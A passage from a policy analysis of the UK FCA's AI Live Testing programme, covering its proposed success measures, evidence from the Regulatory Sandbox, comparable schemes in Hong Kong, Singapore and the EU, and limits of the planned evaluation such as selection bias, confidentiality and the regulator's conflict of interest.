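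Each test should run until there is enough data, but the fixed date means all of them must finish in time for the FCA to write its report. A firm that goes live in September because its preparations took longer may have to stop collecting evidence for the evaluation after three months, even if it needs more. The FCA could publish on time and add a follow-up a year later, when some of the slower outcomes will be known.

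### Measures of activity and measures of benefit

The FCA proposed five measures of success in April 2025 and said the evaluation "may include" them, so it can drop some or add others.

| Proposed measure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms that applied and successfully tested | Activity | What counts as a successful test |
| Types of models | Activity | How well each type worked |
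| Uses in financial services | Activity | Whether customers needed them |
| Potential market impact, if quantifiable | Possible benefit | Who gains and who loses |
| Evidence of positive outcomes for consumers and markets | Benefit | Evidence of negative outcomes |

The first three are easy to count and help show whether firms want the service, but the programme could do well on all three while its products made customers worse off. Market impact is also ambiguous, because a lending model that helps a bank take customers from its rivals has a large effect on the market but may leave borrowers no better off.

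Only the last measure is directly about results for customers, and it covers good results. None of the five measures counts harm. The FCA could also count how many customers received a wrong decision, how many of them the firm found and compensated, and how often a firm had to pause its system.

"Successfully tested" also needs a definition. Suppose an insurer discovers in the second month of testing that its claims assistant misleads customers whose English is poor, and withdraws it. The insurer has no product to launch, but the test has protected thousands of people. Counting this test as a failure would understate the programme's value. The FCA would do better to report separately how many firms completed their tests, how many changed their systems because of what they found, and how many launched.

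### What research found about the Regulatory Sandbox

The FCA has run a broader scheme, the Regulatory Sandbox, since the mid-2010s. Firms use it to test new financial products on a limited number of customers for about six months, with help from an FCA case officer. More than 50 countries have copied the idea, so researchers have studied it more closely than any of the FCA's newer services.

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study, covers the first five sandbox cohorts, for which 375 firms applied and the FCA accepted 118. It examines whether joining helped firms raise money. Young companies often raise more as they grow, so simply comparing each firm before and after it joined would be misleading. The study instead compares firms that had joined with firms that would join later.

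In an invented example, a firm that joined the sandbox in November 2016 raised £1 million in the two years before joining and £1.5 million in the two years after. A firm that did not join until April 2019 raised £1 million and then £1.35 million over the same periods. The first firm's funding grew by £500,000 and the second's by £350,000, so the estimated effect of the sandbox is the difference of £150,000.

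Using data from 2014 to mid-2019, Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised 15% more, or about $700,000, in the two years after joining the sandbox. Their probability of raising any money rose by 50%. The researchers then compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never joined, and found almost the same increase in funding (15.1%). In this comparison, 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, against 60% of the others.

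The gains were larger for small and young firms, and much of the extra money came from foreign investors and investors new to the firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This pattern suggests the sandbox helped mainly by reassuring investors who knew little about a firm and explaining the rules to managers who didn't already know them.

The study is careful, but the FCA did not choose firms at random. It looked for real innovation and a benefit to consumers, and investors like some of the same qualities. Comparing early and late entrants partly solves this problem, because the FCA had selected both. The comparison doesn't rule out that a firm applied just as its product was becoming attractive, or delayed raising money until it had a place. The survival figures are weaker evidence than the funding figures, because they come only from the comparison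 with firms outside the sandbox. The FCA doesn't publish the names of rejected applicants, so the researchers could not use those applicants as a comparison group.

Cornelli and colleagues cite the FCA's 2019 finding that around 80% of the firms that had successfully tested in the sandbox were still operating. In November 2026, the FCA (2026) reported preliminary research showing that about 71% of participants were still active in September. The later figure includes firms that have had many more years in which to fail, and it may also include firms that never finished a test, so the fall doesn't show that the sandbox has got worse.

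Neither figure has a comparison group. The FCA is still investigating whether the surviving firms kept the products they tested. A company that tested a savings app, abandoned it and now sells accounting software would still count as active.

A later paper, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), found evidence of positive externalities, which are benefits to others who did not take part. For example, one firm's test might show its rivals that the rules allow a certain kind of product. Such benefits would be good news for the FCA, which hopes that AI Live Testing will help the whole industry. But if firms outside the sandbox also gained from it, the earlier study's comparison with them would understate the sandbox's effect.

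### Why funding and survival say little about harm

Investors fund companies they expect to make a profit, and a company can profit from harming its customers. The payday lender Wonga attracted large investments and grew quickly. In 2014, after the FCA raised concerns about its affordability checks, Wonga agreed to write off £220 million owed by 330,000 customers. The sandbox did not exist yet, but for years Wonga would have scored well on both funding and survival.

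A startup's closure can also be a good result. If a test shows that nobody can make its product safe, the startup may run out of money, but its potential customers are better off. Cornelli and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they say it was too early to evaluate the sandbox's effects on competition or on how much consumers gained.

Venture capital raised and survival rates are even less useful as measures for AI Live Testing. Barclays and NatWest don't need venture capital, and they will almost certainly still exist in three years whatever happens to their AI tests. There are too few smaller participants to learn much from their survival. Even if all 14 participants were startups, the difference between a 75% and a 60% survival rate would be about two firms.

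The research gives the FCA a reason to be careful about how others interpret participation in AI Live Testing. If a place in the Regulatory Sandbox reassured investors, a place in AI Live Testing may reassure customers and business partners. A pension provider might buy a supplier's AI tool partly because it believes the FCA has tested it, although the FCA does not certify tools in the programme. The evaluators could ask participants whether they have mentioned the programme in sales meetings and what their clients thought it meant.

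### Is the programme the first of its kind?

In April 2025 the FCA said it didn't believe anyone had offered a service similar to AI Live Testing elsewhere. When it named the first cohort, it called the programme "the first of its kind in the financial sector". Whether this is right depends on how similar another programme must be to count.

The FCA's Regulatory Sandbox is the most similar programme to AI Live Testing. It already involves real customers and accepts products that use AI. Of the latest applications to the sandbox and to Innovation Pathways, a service that helps firms understand the rules, 37% involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. AI Live Testing adds specialists in testing AI and a plan based on each system's risks. It also attracts different firms. About 70% of applications to the Regulatory Sandbox come from firms no more than two years old, while the AI Live Testing cohorts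 include several of Britain's largest banks.

Hong Kong started earlier, in August 2024, when the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, launched a generative AI sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology hub. The first group, announced that December, had 15 uses of AI from ten banks, and the second, in October 2025, had 27 uses from 20 banks. The banks get computing power, technical help and feedback from their supervisor. The FCA offers very similar support, but the Hong Kong scheme concentrates on trials in a controlled environment, which makes it closer to the Supercharged Sandbox than to a live test with customers.

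Singapore presents a different challenge to the FCA's claim. In its 2025 proposal, the FCA mentioned only Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which develops a framework and software for standardised technical tests. But in February 2025, two months before the proposal, the foundation and Singapore's media and technology regulator began a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers. It covered 17 companies in several industries, including finance, and a permanent sandbox followed in July. Like the FCA, the organisers wanted to test whole applications and not just the models inside them. The main difference is that no financial regulator runs the scheme, so its organisers cannot tell a bank how a conduct rule applies or waive the rule.

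The FCA reported that a few respondents to its proposal wanted it to link AI Live Testing to AI Verify or the US NIST framework. A bank operating in London and Singapore could then reuse some of its test results. Standard tests would also make firms easier to compare. They would work best for general weaknesses, such as whether a chatbot reveals private data, and less well for questions that depend on British rules, such as whether a suggestion about a pension counts as advice.

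The European Union has the most detailed rules on live tests. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires member states to set up AI sandboxes and allows companies to test some high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, in real conditions outside the sandboxes. A lender has to submit a test plan to a national authority, which for a bank would usually be its financial supervisor. The people in the test must give informed consent and can leave at any time, and the lender must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and may be extended for another six.

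The FCA requires neither consent nor a fixed time limit, so its programme is more flexible but gives customers fewer specific protections. A company in an EU sandbox will not be fined for breaking the AI Act if it follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. The FCA does not offer this protection, although some firms requested a similar safe harbour. For now, a European lender has little reason to go through the procedure, because the requirements for high-risk systems are likely to apply only from December 2027.

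The FCA therefore has a good case for being first if the claim is narrow. It seems to be the first financial regulator to run a dedicated programme in which firms test AI on real customers with both regulatory and technical help. But others had already run supervised AI trials in banking and independent tests of AI applications, and the FCA could learn from them.

### A few willing firms

The programme's 14 firms are a small group, and an unusual one because they volunteered and the FCA chose them partly for their readiness. A firm with something to hide would probably not apply. The results could therefore make AI in finance look safer than it is.

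The FCA can reply that it is not running a survey and that one case is enough to show that a problem exists. If a bank's assistant gives personal advice whenever a customer asks "What would you do?", other banks should check for the same fault, even if the first bank is unusual. Careful firms may also be the best source of good methods.

This is a persuasive defence of the programme as a way to discover problems, but it doesn't help the FCA estimate how common they are. If none of the participants found a serious fault, that would be weak evidence about the hundreds of firms that never applied. Even at participating firms, a six-month test can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

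### No comparison group

The FCA will find it hard to show that the programme caused any improvement. If 12 of the 14 firms launch their products and report few complaints, the FCA's advice may have prevented serious mistakes, or the firms might have done just as well without it.

The FCA is better placed to investigate this than outside researchers were with the Regulatory Sandbox, because it knows which firms it turned down. About 45 firms applied to the first cohort without getting a place. The FCA could ask them whether they launched their products, how long it took and what went wrong. It would have to allow for having chosen the participants for their readiness, perhaps by comparing them with applicants that narrowly missed out.

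If the programme becomes permanent, the FCA could go further by drawing lots when it has, say, 20 suitable applicants for ten places, and offering the others a place six months later. Firms might find this arbitrary, and the panel would have less control over the mix of products. But the FCA already turns away suitable firms without explaining how it weighs its criteria, so a lottery among equally good candidates would hardly be less fair. After several years, the FCA could compare the two groups without its choice of firms skewing the results.

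Individual tests can have a comparison group even when the programme doesn't. The evaluation should list the firms that used one, because their results are stronger evidence than reports that customers were satisfied.

### Confidential results

The FCA's promise of confidentiality protects trade secrets and makes firms more willing to admit mistakes. It may also distort the public record, because firms have much more reason to approve accounts of their successes than of their failures.

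Respondents wanted anonymous case studies, but it will be hard to keep the firms anonymous. For example, readers would probably guess that a case study about agentic payments described GoCardless.

Combined figures would reveal less about individual firms. The FCA could report, for example, that the 14 firms found 60 significant faults, of which 25 involved misleading answers, 20 involved customers' data and 15 involved staff who approved outputs without checking them. It could add how many of these faults the firms had missed in laboratory tests. That number would help other firms decide whether a live test was worthwhile, and it would not identify anyone.

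The FCA could also copy medical researchers, who register a trial and its main measures before it starts. Each firm would agree at the outset which results the FCA could publish, whatever they turned out to be. It is too late to do this for the first two cohorts, but the evaluation could at least state how many tests it leaves out and why.

### An advantage for the firms admitted

Participants get access to regulators and testing experts that their competitors do not. Research on the Regulatory Sandbox suggests that such help can be valuable. A lender that learns how the FCA interprets a rule might launch its product months before a rival that has to pay lawyers to estimate how the FCA will interpret it.

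If AI Live Testing works like the older sandbox, small and young firms will benefit most, which could help them compete with large banks. The FCA can also share what it learns with everyone. But several places have gone to companies that already have large legal and technical teams, including two to Lloyds' Scottish Widows.

Participants will unavoidably get some advantage in a programme with limited places, and this seems acceptable if it is short. The FCA could shorten it by publishing each answer useful to other firms soon after giving it, with the participant's details removed. If the FCA tells one participant that a chatbot may explain a pension charge but not compare two funds for a particular customer, every pension provider should be able to read that within weeks. Waiting for the evaluation could give the participant a head start of up to a year.

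### A regulator that both promotes and polices AI

The FCA wants firms to adopt AI but must also protect customers from it. It helps a firm launch a product and may later have to decide whether to punish that firm. Staff who have spent six months improving a product may find it harder to see its faults.

There are good arguments for combining the two roles. Supervisors who have seen AI systems up close will ask better questions, and a firm can fix a problem much more cheaply before a full launch than after an investigation. The FCA's growth objective is only secondary, so promoting AI at customers' expense would go against its legal duties. Some critics, including the Treasury Committee, have complained that the FCA does too little to help firms understand the rules.

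The conflict of interest is greatest in the evaluation. The FCA designed the programme, chose and advised the firms, and proposed the measures of success, and it will now write the report that helps it decide whether to continue. Its technical partner, Advai, also benefits if the programme continues. The report won't necessarily be dishonest, but people tend to judge their own projects favourably.

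The FCA could give academics confidential access to the test data and let them publish their own assessment. Cornelli and colleagues had no role in running the Regulatory Sandbox but produced the most useful evidence on it, and they would have learned more with the list of rejected firms. The FCA could also say, before it publishes the results, what would persuade it to close or redesign the programme, such as most participants saying they would have made the same changes without its help, or firms repeatedly failing to find the customers their systems had harmed.
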